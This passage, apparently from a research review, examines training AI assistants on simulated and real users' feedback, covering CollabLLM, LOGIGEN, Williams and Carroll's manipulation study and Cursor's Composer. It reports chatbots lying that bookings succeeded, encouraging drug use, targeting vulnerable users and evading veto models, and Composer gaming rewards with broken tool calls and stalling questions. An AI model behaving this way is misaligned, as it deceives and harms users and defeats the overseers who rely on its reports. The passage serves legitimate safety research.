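Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They had to exchange at least eight messages with it, rate the interaction every three exchanges, and rate the document and the whole experience at the end.

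CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Users rated its documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57% gave a 9 or 10, compared with 39% for the untrained model. CollabLLM's ratings rose as the conversation went on, while the untrained model's fell. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", and a user of the untrained model complained that it had agreed with almost everything.

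These are good results from real users about their experience of the assistant, but they don't show whether it changed what people set out to write. The study could have tested this well, because participants first answered at least six planning questions about their piece, and the assistant did not see the answers. Wu and colleagues told participants not to worry if the conversation took them in a different direction. Comparing the plans with the finished documents would have shown how often that happened with each assistant, but they report no such comparison.

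Even a large difference between the plan and the document would need careful interpretation, since people often improve on their first plans. It would help to ask people a week later which they preferred, and to have readers judge the documents without knowing which assistant was involved, but the study did neither. It also didn't follow up to see whether people became more reliant on the assistant. And because everybody had to complete eight exchanges, we can't tell from the time saved how soon people would have chosen to stop.

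### LOGIGEN checks the database

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge models in its reward. Its agents handle requests such as booking business travel by talking to a simulated customer and making changes in a database. Each task has a starting database and a target, and the agent succeeds only if the final database matches the target, apart from technical details such as record numbers and timestamps.

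In one LOGIGEN task, a company director wants a business-class flight for less than $500, a price at which directors don't need a manager's approval, and then a hotel for around $250 from a preferred vendor. If the agent says it has booked the flight but hasn't, the database stays the same and the agent gets no reward. If it talks the director out of the hotel, the hotel record is missing and the task fails. The database also enforces company rules, so trying to book business class for a junior employee produces an error however good the agent's explanation is.

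An agent that gets a reward only for complete success may rarely get one on long tasks, so Zeng and colleagues also reward partial progress. They count the records that differ between the current database and the target, and compare this with the number that differed at the start:

progress = 1 − (differences now ÷ differences at the start)

Each successful action earns a reward equal to the change in progress, and an action that breaks a rule incurs a penalty. If four records differ at the start and booking the flight corrects two of them, the booking earns 0.5. Undoing the booking later would lose the same amount.

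This training raised the share of tasks that a model with 32 billion parameters completed on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark covering retail, airlines and telecoms, from 40.7% to 79.5%. Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the customer in both training and this test, so some of the improvement might come from the model adapting to that particular simulated customer.

The database check prevents the agent from passing through conversation alone, but conversation still affects the result. The simulated customer is given the budget, preferences and conditions of the task, with instructions to reveal them only as needed. An agent that gets the customer to reveal more of these details, or to reveal them sooner, will find the target more easily.

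### An agent that suited one simulated customer

Zeng and colleagues were concerned about a kind of reward hacking (earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend) that they call user-simulator hacking. The agent would learn phrases that get extra hints or favourable answers from the particular language model simulating the user, which would raise the agent's score without improving its general ability.

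To test for it, they trained two agents from the same starting model on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, but at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0.1, the simulated customer would respond to the same message in nearly the same way each time, and at 1.0 its responses varied much more.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its training reward stayed high and it still did well when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose and eventually overtook the other agent's.

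The curves show that the first agent came to depend on something about the simulated customer it was trained with, but not what that was. Zeng and colleagues infer that the agent had found exploitable phrasing, but they print no transcripts in which it uses any. Their appendices contain a sample task, its company rules and the simulator's instructions, but no conversations.

A more ordinary explanation is overfitting, in which an agent learns habits too specific to its training conditions, without finding any way to influence the customer. Suppose the predictable customer always gave its budget and dates together. An agent could learn to start booking as soon as it heard a budget. It would then book too early and fail with a customer who gave the dates later. Transcripts could help distinguish the two explanations, as could a count of how much information the customer revealed before and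 after training.

Even if the agent did learn to draw out hints, this would be a mild form of influence. The database still had to match the customer's original request, so the agent was not rewarded for changing that request. With a real customer, asking in a way that gets fuller answers could simply be good service. The result is more worrying for systems rewarded for the simulated user's approval, because a favourable answer can itself be the reward. Williams and Carroll studied that case with simulated users whose feedback could be gamed.

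### More varied and more realistic users

Zeng and colleagues conclude that simulated users should be more diverse. They regard a higher temperature as only a first step, and suggest using several models, a range of personalities, and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

Suh and colleagues ran a broader test, pairing each of their assistants with simulated users that were not used in its training. The table shows average scores from judge models, out of 100.

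| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with a simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Based on a separate set of real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with the same kind of user, but by only 12 with either of the others. Adding personas, such as an instruction to be impatient, made the gains carry over better. Learning from real messages worked best, including with the role-playing user, which this assistant had not trained with.

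Suh and colleagues found that switching the role-playing simulator to larger and newer models did not significantly improve the assistants trained with it. Simulators that learned from real messages did produce better assistants as they got larger. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently when it plays a user but doesn't behave more like a real user.

The same judge models provided the training rewards and the scores in the table. The table can therefore show whether an assistant depends on a simulator's habits, but an assistant that had learned to please the judges would score well in every row. Suh and colleagues also used different judges on a benchmark of real users' tasks, and training with the simulator based on real messages again produced the best assistant.

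Suh and colleagues' human study is harder to reconcile with CollabLLM's. Wu and colleagues trained with a role-playing simulator and found clear gains with real people, whereas Suh and colleagues found no detectable gain from training with one. The teams used different models and rewards. Wu and colleagues also had each participant rate a single assistant, while Suh and colleagues showed replies from two assistants side by side. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so a role-playing simulator may be good enough for some purposes.

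Role-playing simulators also tend to make tasks too easy. *MIMESIS*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Meta and two universities, compares simulated and real customers on an earlier version of the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but in 82% to 84% of cases when leading commercial models played the customer. Small models without special training made the tasks too hard, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

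Real users are sometimes easier than simulated ones, though. Qian and colleagues had real people play two guessing games with their assistants, and the assistants did better than with a simulated partner. In one game, the smaller assistant scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with the simulator. The simulator mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered clues, which a customer with a complaint might be less willing to do.

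The *MIMESIS* simulator was trained on real conversations and users' own accounts of their thinking. Its training also covered 13 awkward user behaviours, such as hiding judging criteria, gradually changing demands, and not answering clarifying questions. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across nine simulated users not used in their training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with all nine. This supports the idea that realistic training users make an agent less dependent on one simulator, although the main experiments tested the agents only on other simulators.

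The eight environments in the test follow the setup of Qian and colleagues, which includes the persuasion task. An agent can raise its score on that task by getting better at changing the simulated user's mind, so a higher score does not mean less steering.

### Realistic users can be influenced too

More variety among simulated users should help most against tricks that work on only a few users. Suppose a phrase raises the reward by 0.30 when it works and lowers it by 0.05 when it doesn't, because it wastes a turn. If the only simulated user always falls for it, the phrase gains 0.30 each time. If one in ten simulated users falls for it, the average result is a loss of 0.015 (0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.05), and training will discourage it.

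Suppose another phrase works on 60% of real people, perhaps because they tend to accept whatever an expert recommends. With a realistic set of simulated users, the phrase gains 0.16 on average. A stubborn, unrealistic simulator would have given the assistant no reason to learn it. Greater realism can therefore remove an incentive to exploit a simulator's oddities but add one to exploit common human weaknesses, if the reward depends on the result.

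What the reward is tied to therefore matters more. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulators that write a private reaction to each reply, with a rating from 1 to 5, before they answer. This rating can be used as the assistant's reward in place of a separate judge's score, which cut the computing needed for training by more than half. On a benchmark that checks replies against lists of requirements, the resulting assistant met 41.4% of the requirements, compared with 41.1% for one trained with the same simulator and a separate judge, and 28.8% for the untrained model.

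The simulators' ratings are also more realistic than those of role-playing models. Across 909 conversations in which real people had rated an assistant, the smallest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with theirs, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order. At 0.38, a reply could still often get a high rating from the simulator but a low one from a person.

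Unlike CollabLLM's task score, this kind of reward does not rely on a reference solution. It resembles the real-time reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison. If an assistant persuaded the simulated user that a rough summary was all it needed, the assistant would get full credit for a high rating of that summary. The simulators' training data also limited their private reactions to things a user could realistically notice, such as a missing part or the wrong format. That limit makes sense for simulating a realistic user, but it means a convincing error can earn full marks. Naous and colleagues did not test whether their assistants had learned to exploit either weakness. Their benchmark would catch some convincing errors, because it uses requirements that the simulator did not set.

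Simulators based on past conversations may also become less realistic as the assistant changes during training, a risk that Suh and colleagues caution about. Their main simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. If training produced an assistant with a new way of talking people into easier tasks, those records might contain few examples of how people respond to it. The simulator would have to extrapolate, and might give in too easily or not at all. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining simulators as the assistant develops, or starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one so it has less time to drift. Developers can also avoid the simulator by training on real users, as Cursor does with Composer, but this exposes those users to any steering the assistant learns.

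## Williams and Carroll's experiment: chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

In LOGIGEN, the agent gets no reward for pleasing the simulated customer unless the database also ends up correct. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained chatbots with the simulated user's approval as the whole reward. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots were lying about bookings, encouraging drug use and nudging undecided users into risky choices. The researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but are weak evidence of how often it would.

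Williams and Carroll first posted the study in November 2024, and its chatbots were small even for the time. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Before the experiments began, the model had already gone through safety training and behaved well, except in some conversations about risky choices.

### Rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down

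The training imitates a company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, updates its chatbot, and releases the new version to collect more. Each round had four steps:

1. The current chatbot held thousands of conversations with simulated users, each with a different starting point.
2. A second language model put itself in the user's place and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The conversation's score was the average of these ratings.
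3. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. An update made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The update method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from separate good and bad examples. This suits thumbs ratings, because RLHF needs comparisons between replies to the same message, and users rarely rate two. The researchers got similar results with a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations, though more slowly and less reliably. They think the underlying cause is the imperfect feedback, and they expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

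Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 starting points. No training run used the same one twice, so the chatbots could not succeed by memorising answers.

### Four settings and their ratings

In two of the four settings, the chatbot replies once. In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or violent anger, and in the political setting, the user's question reveals their ideology. The chatbot replies twice in the other two settings. In one, it tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always fails. In the other, a user asks whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling, and later reports what they did.

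The researchers' instructions to the rating model determined what counted as a good reply. In therapy talk, the researchers made some or all of the users gameable, meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. For example, gameable overspenders wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while other overspenders wanted it to tell them not to. The political users preferred replies that matched their ideology, and the booking users disliked errors.

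The table shows the average rating that each chatbot received in each setting, including settings it had not trained in.

| Training | Therapy talk, gameable users | Therapy talk, other users | Booking | Advice on an action | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 | 2.91 | 8.35 | 6.76 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 | 4.62 | 8.00 | 9.56 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 2.89 | 8.23 | 6.60 |
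| Booking | 3.87 | 6.33 | 8.28 | 8.37 | 6.93 |
| Advice on an action | 5.66 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 9.50 | 6.36 |
| Politics | 4.54 | 6.42 | 2.46 | 8.41 | 9.62 |

These ratings measure only approval. In the booking setting, the average rating rose from 2.91 to 8.28 although the tool failed every time, so none of the increase came from better service. The researchers measured harm separately, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and by this measure harmful behaviour became much more common. In the political setting, the chatbot already agreed with users a good deal before training. Afterward it agreed with even the most extreme views, and in one conversation it praised Stalin's use of force.

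Some of this behaviour spread to settings a chatbot had not been trained in. The chatbot trained to give advice scored 7.68 in the booking setting, where it consistently lied that bookings had gone through. The chatbot trained on therapy talk with only gameable users agreed with political users almost as readily as the one trained on politics. Training on bookings had much less effect in other settings, and it slightly lowered the ratings in therapy talk.

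The researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All three became significantly more harmful, so the effect isn't unique to Llama. The researchers had tuned the training settings less carefully for these models and regard the results as a lower bound on how harmful the models could become.

### Bookings that never happened

In one booking conversation, a user wants a table for two at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The chatbot asks for the details and calls the booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. An honest reply would say that the booking failed, and the simulated user would probably give it a low rating. After training, the chatbot instead congratulates the couple and tells the user that the table is booked.

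The trained chatbot avoided mentioning the error in three ways. Sometimes it lied. Sometimes it raised doubts about the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. And sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, and asked for more information.

The chatbot's instructions probably made these tactics easier to learn, because they said that the user couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. But the same instructions told the chatbot never to give booking details that hadn't come from a successful tool call, and the training overrode this rule even though some of the error messages repeated it.

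The lie earns a high rating because the couple rate the reply before they arrive at the restaurant. A later rating would reflect what they found there, which is the idea behind a training method called RLHS. Unlike in therapy talk, the lie also fools sensible users, because users can't see what the tool returned. A paid rater who saw only the chat couldn't see it either.

A database check like LOGIGEN's would have rewarded neither the lie nor an honest reply, because every reply would have failed the check. To teach a chatbot to admit failure, a developer has to give it some reward for doing so.

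### Advice that changes what the user does

The setting where users ask for advice comes closest to the incentive described earlier, in which an assistant gains by changing what the user does next. The user starts out undecided about taking a risk. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates on a five-point scale how likely the user is to take it, and the simulation picks the user's decision at random with odds based on that estimate. The user then reports back, and the chatbot replies again. Users who took the risk always had a good experience, which tended to raise their rating of the second reply.

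In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the medicine that stops the body from rejecting the new organ. The trained chatbot suggests "a little break". The patient skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful, and the chatbot celebrates with them. The conversation ends before any damage to the organ could affect a rating.

Training greatly increased the share of users who took the risky action. The chatbot often did this by leaving out the dangers, without arguing for the action. Average ratings rose only from 8.35 to 9.50, because users had already liked the untrained chatbot's replies.

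It is hard to tell how much of this change came from the rating of the second reply. The score averaged both ratings, and the researchers had told the rating model that the user was emotional and hated answers that felt scripted. A permissive first reply might have scored higher even if the user's decision had not affected the second rating. Training another chatbot on the first rating alone would show whether the second one mattered. Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison with their air hockey robot.

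Williams and colleagues acknowledge that risky actions don't always turn out so pleasantly. They suggest that a chatbot could learn to recognise the users likely to enjoy the risk at first and encourage only them.

### Two gameable users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy training with only 2% of users gameable. Each user came with notes, labelled as the chatbot's memory of them, that included a few character traits. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

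The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The versions differed only in character traits. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should shout at them more.

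A company that watched only its average rating would have concluded that its product had improved. The rating rose by 2.20 points with gameable users, from 4.30 to 6.50, and by 0.35 with everyone else, from 6.79 to 7.14. If 2% of users are gameable, the average rises by about 0.39 (0.02 × 2.20 + 0.98 × 0.35). Gameable users account for only about 11% of that increase, and the rest comes from users whom the chatbot still treats well.

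In a blog post about the study, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers write that the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how much harm those users received. The difference looks somewhat larger in those users' ratings, which had risen to 8.61 when training included only gameable users. Either way, the chatbot learned to treat gameable users harmfully even when they were only 2% of the users in training.

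The researchers argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training text mentions the city. Similarly, if 2% of the million ratings a service collects came from gameable users, it would have 20,000 ratings from them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also reports experiments in which a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information to others.

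Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot with a memory of its users can learn which tricks work on which users, so the personal details that make it more useful can also make this kind of steering more precise.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

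Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hope to spot harmful behaviour by reading it. The researchers tested whether this works on a chatbot trained on therapy-talk conversations in which 10% of the simulated users were gameable. They gave it a private scratchpad, which it had not used in training, and told it to keep questioning its goals until it reached the root of its motivation.

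In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. One user, Pedro, had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. When the notes described Pedro as dependent on the chatbot, it concluded that he needed the drug to keep working. When they described him as open to other ways to manage stress, it planned to help him get through the week without the drug.

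The researchers then tried to rule out any such justification. They invented a user who had never taken the drug, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The chatbot still recommended it in most of the 20 replies they sampled, sometimes insisting that the doctors were wrong and sometimes reversing what they had said. Its reasoning led it to advise against the drug in only one of the 20, and the researchers found no other case like it in their analysis.

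They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do. The chatbot occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses, but it gave well-meaning justifications far more often. A monitor that searched for malicious plans would therefore miss most of these cases.

This part of the study is the least systematic, because the researchers read examples instead of measuring rates. The unusual instructions also pushed the chatbot to produce elaborate motives, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer. The reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate users.

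*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tested motivated reasoning more directly. After reinforcement learning, the researchers gave models a list of principles that contradicted what the training had rewarded. As training went on, all the models learned to disregard the principles, and a judge model found steadily more motivated reasoning. In some tests, the training rewarded models for choosing one kind of option over another, so the effect is not limited to flattering vulnerable users.

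### Safety data and standard tests

As a first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of human judgements about which replies are more helpful or less harmful, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but in therapy conversations the chatbot was about as harmful as before.

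The researchers also checked whether standard tests would expose the trained chatbots. The first test in the table measures how much a user's hint about the answer to a quiz question changes the chatbot's accuracy. The second measures how much a user's stated opinion of a piece of work, such as a poem, changes the tone of the chatbot's feedback on it. Both test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of the chatbot's 25 continuations was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

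| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on an action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests gave some warning about the chatbots trained on politics and on therapy talk with only gameable users, but none about the chatbot that had learned to lie about bookings or the one that targeted 2% of users. The chatbot trained with safety data still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy talk, yet it scored better than the original model on every test. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

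A critic of the study pointed out that none of these tests was designed to detect manipulation. Carroll replied that the team had found no suitable public test. The tests also left out the notes that told the chatbot it was talking to a gameable user, and Carroll guessed that adding them would greatly raise the scores. In the comments on the researchers' blog post, one reader suggested regularly testing a chatbot with each user's stored memory. The researchers thought this would be affordable and would catch some of the harmful behaviour, but probably not all of it.

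### Two ways past a veto

The second safeguard was a veto model, which removes conversations it judges harmful from the training data. GPT-4o-mini played this role in four versions:

- The basic version answered whether the chatbot's replies were harmful.
- The constitutional version answered the same question using a long list of principles, including honesty and respect for privacy.
- The five-point version rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
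- The negative-training version used the basic question, but the conversations it rejected became thumbs-down examples.

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the strengths of different versions didn't reliably help. The researchers found two reasons for this.

In therapy talk and politics, the veto model caught most of the seriously harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. Suppose the veto removes everything above 2 on the harm scale. Of the remaining replies, an indulgent one at 1.8 gets a better rating from a gameable user than a cautious one at 1.2. The update makes the chatbot more indulgent, and some of its next replies score 2.5. The veto removes those too, but the most indulgent of the permitted replies still get the highest ratings, so training keeps pushing the chatbot to be more indulgent.

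By the end of training on therapy talk, the veto model was rejecting almost every conversation. The company could also use the veto model to block harmful replies before users saw them, but that would block nearly everything the chatbot said to gameable users. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough. Developers would also have to keep ratings from consistently favouring the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

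In the booking setting, the veto model stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The veto model failed to detect this, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

One of these users was considering a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The original chatbot admitted to a technical problem and offered to try again. After ordinary training, the chatbot invented ticket details. After training with a veto, it didn't mention that the tool had failed, but agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first.

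A made-up example shows why the veto had this effect. Suppose an honest admission of failure gets a rating of 3, discouragement gets a 6 and a lie gets an 8. Without a veto, training favours the lie. If the veto stops lies from becoming good examples, training favours discouragement, because users still prefer it to hearing about an error.

Discouragement is also harder for a judge to recognise. The user had raised the worry about subtitles, and a thoughtful friend might have given the same advice. The advice is misleading because the chatbot is hiding the fact that it couldn't have sold them a ticket. A customer given a false confirmation will eventually find out, but someone who decides against the festival may never learn what the chatbot hid.

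A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model, might be better at connecting the failed tool call with the sudden concern about subtitles. But the chatbot needs to find only one rewarded way of hiding the error that the judge misses. Rewarding honesty more would reduce the incentive to hide the error by any method.

### Was the chatbot told whom to target?

The most pointed criticism was of the claim that chatbots learn to identify vulnerable users. One critic objected that the notes given to the chatbot directly identified which users were easy to manipulate, so it hardly had to work this out itself. The critic considered the study a toy demonstration and thought its main lesson was that the user and the rater should not be the same person.

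Carroll, posting as micahcarroll, conceded that the notes were a poor design choice that the team made early and kept, and that one figure caption had wrongly described the increase in sycophancy scores as small. But he argued that calling a user gullible is different from telling the chatbot to manipulate them, and that safety training should make a chatbot more careful with such a person. He added that these users were not really gullible, because they gave high ratings only to replies that encouraged what they already wanted to do.

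At the suggestion of anonymous reviewers, Williams and colleagues ran further experiments, which they describe in an appendix. In these, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the available clues:

- In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target those who liked red, and it learned harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility.
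- In another, there were no notes, but the opening messages differed fairly clearly. Gameable users were more inclined to make excuses for the behaviour they were struggling with. The chatbot again learned faster than with the original notes.
- In a harder version, the differences between the messages were subtle. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart from a single message, but did better after seeing a second one.
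- In the last version, both groups had identical opening messages, so only the user's later response could give them away. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour, but often misjudged which kind of user it was talking to.

In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users.

The result with colours is good evidence against the idea that the word "gullible" had prompted the chatbot to manipulate people. It doesn't fully address the concern that the chatbot was told whom to target, because colour identified gameable users as perfectly as the original notes had. The last two versions do address this concern, but half of their users were gameable, instead of 2%.

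The ratings in the first table suggest how much that difference could matter. Compared with the original model, the chatbot trained only on gameable users gained 4.31 points with them and lost 5.37 with everyone else. On those figures, harmful advice raises the expected rating only if the user has more than about a 55% chance of being gameable. Suppose a phrase appears in the messages of 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. If half of all users are gameable, someone who uses the phrase has a 79% chance of being gameable. If only 2% of users are gameable, that chance falls to 7%, and honest advice has the higher expected rating.

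A chatbot that isn't told which users are gameable would therefore need much better clues to target them when they are a small minority than when they are half of the population. Real assistants might have such clues. Carroll suggests that a chatbot could ask a revealing question before choosing how to respond, or remember that a user believes lottery tickets are a good investment. He agrees that more experiments are needed on how well models can judge users from conversation alone.

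The critic also cited an earlier study in which researchers at Anthropic tried to get models to tamper with their own rewards and found only 7 cases in 36,000. Carroll thought exploration might explain the difference. A chatbot can immediately get a slightly better rating by becoming slightly more indulgent, so training can lead it to extreme behaviour in small steps. Reward tampering has fewer intermediate steps for training to reinforce.

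### Short conversations and simulated users

The study is weaker evidence about long horizons than its results might suggest. Only the booking and advice settings had a second reply. In the therapy talk and politics settings, the chatbot replied once, so it learned to encourage harmful behaviour without any reward from later turns. Myopic training would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the immediate rating.

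The theory discussed earlier predicts that longer horizons can make more kinds of influence worthwhile. In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues extended the training to as many as ten steps, but it became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They conclude that their method wasn't good enough at learning over long conversations. That seems fair, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the theory. Better methods for multi-turn training could give a different result.

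The users' standards could not change either, because the researchers had fixed them in the rating model's instructions. The chatbots changed what users did and misled them about bookings, but the study doesn't show that their preferences changed. The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

No real people took part in the experiment. Repeatedly training a chatbot on real users and releasing each version would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy talk, might have been unethical. The researchers instead pointed to a study by Wen and others, which found that training on human raters' feedback had made models better at misleading people about whether the models' answers were correct. That support looks weaker now, because Carroll later tried to build on the study, and he and his co-workers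 published a post questioning in its title whether the study's evidence is valid.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. One of these platforms was run by Chai Research, whose engagement filter Irvine and colleagues described. This suggests that training on feedback may have contributed to those replies, but nobody has shown that it caused them. AI companion platforms may also attract more vulnerable users than other services do.

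Researchers have since built some of the tests that were missing in 2024. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, though it also relies on simulated users, who may not resist manipulation as real people would. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) goes further by using human participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants talked to models about public policy, finance and health, and made decisions to which the researchers attached real stakes. The researchers measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. A test like this could compare the same model before and after training on user feedback. The training could still use simulated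 users, so real people would need to talk to the trained model only briefly and under supervision.

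## Cursor's Composer: a coding assistant trained on its users' responses

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A programmer describes a change, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor trains the model behind this agent, Composer, on users' responses. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the training and gave two examples of reward hacking that arose during it. Their account is short and comes from the company that sells the product, but it reports failures as well as gains and involves real users.

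### From users' responses to a new version

Composer does most of its learning in simulated coding environments. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for one version of the model, which practises with the same tools that Cursor's users have. Jackson and colleagues find that it is much easier to simulate a computer in this way than the person directing it. They therefore add a stage that uses real people, which they call real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle takes about five hours:

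1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. An update adjusts the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests. If it is not significantly worse at anything, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The speed matters because it lets the model learn from conversations that it, or a nearly identical version, had. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The loop resembles Williams and colleagues' experiment, but with programmers instead of simulated users.

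Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the improved version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter.

An assistant can also raise the share of its edits that users keep by attempting fewer risky ones. Suppose users make 100 requests, and they keep 90% of the edits for the 60 easy requests and 50% for the 40 risky ones. If the assistant attempts everything, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of attempting half the risky edits, and users never get those edits, they keep 64 of 80. The share rises from 74% to 80%, but users end up with ten fewer edits that they wanted. One of the two reward hacks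 worked this way, though Cursor's tests before each release make a crude version less likely, and nothing suggests that attempting less explains the reported gain.

### Broken tool calls

Composer opens files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned it a negative reward.

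Since discarded examples earn neither good nor bad rewards, this habit probably grew because of the examples that remained. Failed attempts at hard tasks earned bad rewards and became less likely, which made every other response more likely, including broken calls. On easy tasks, successful attempts earned good rewards and became more likely, which made broken calls less likely. A model could therefore end up breaking its calls mainly on hard tasks without any plan to hide its failures.

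Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. The hack exploited a gap in how Cursor prepared its data and didn't depend on any change in what the user wanted or did.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes. A bad edit can lower the reward, but a question contains no code to penalise. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

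Cursor has not published its reward, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −2 if they reject it, while a question earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for editing is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

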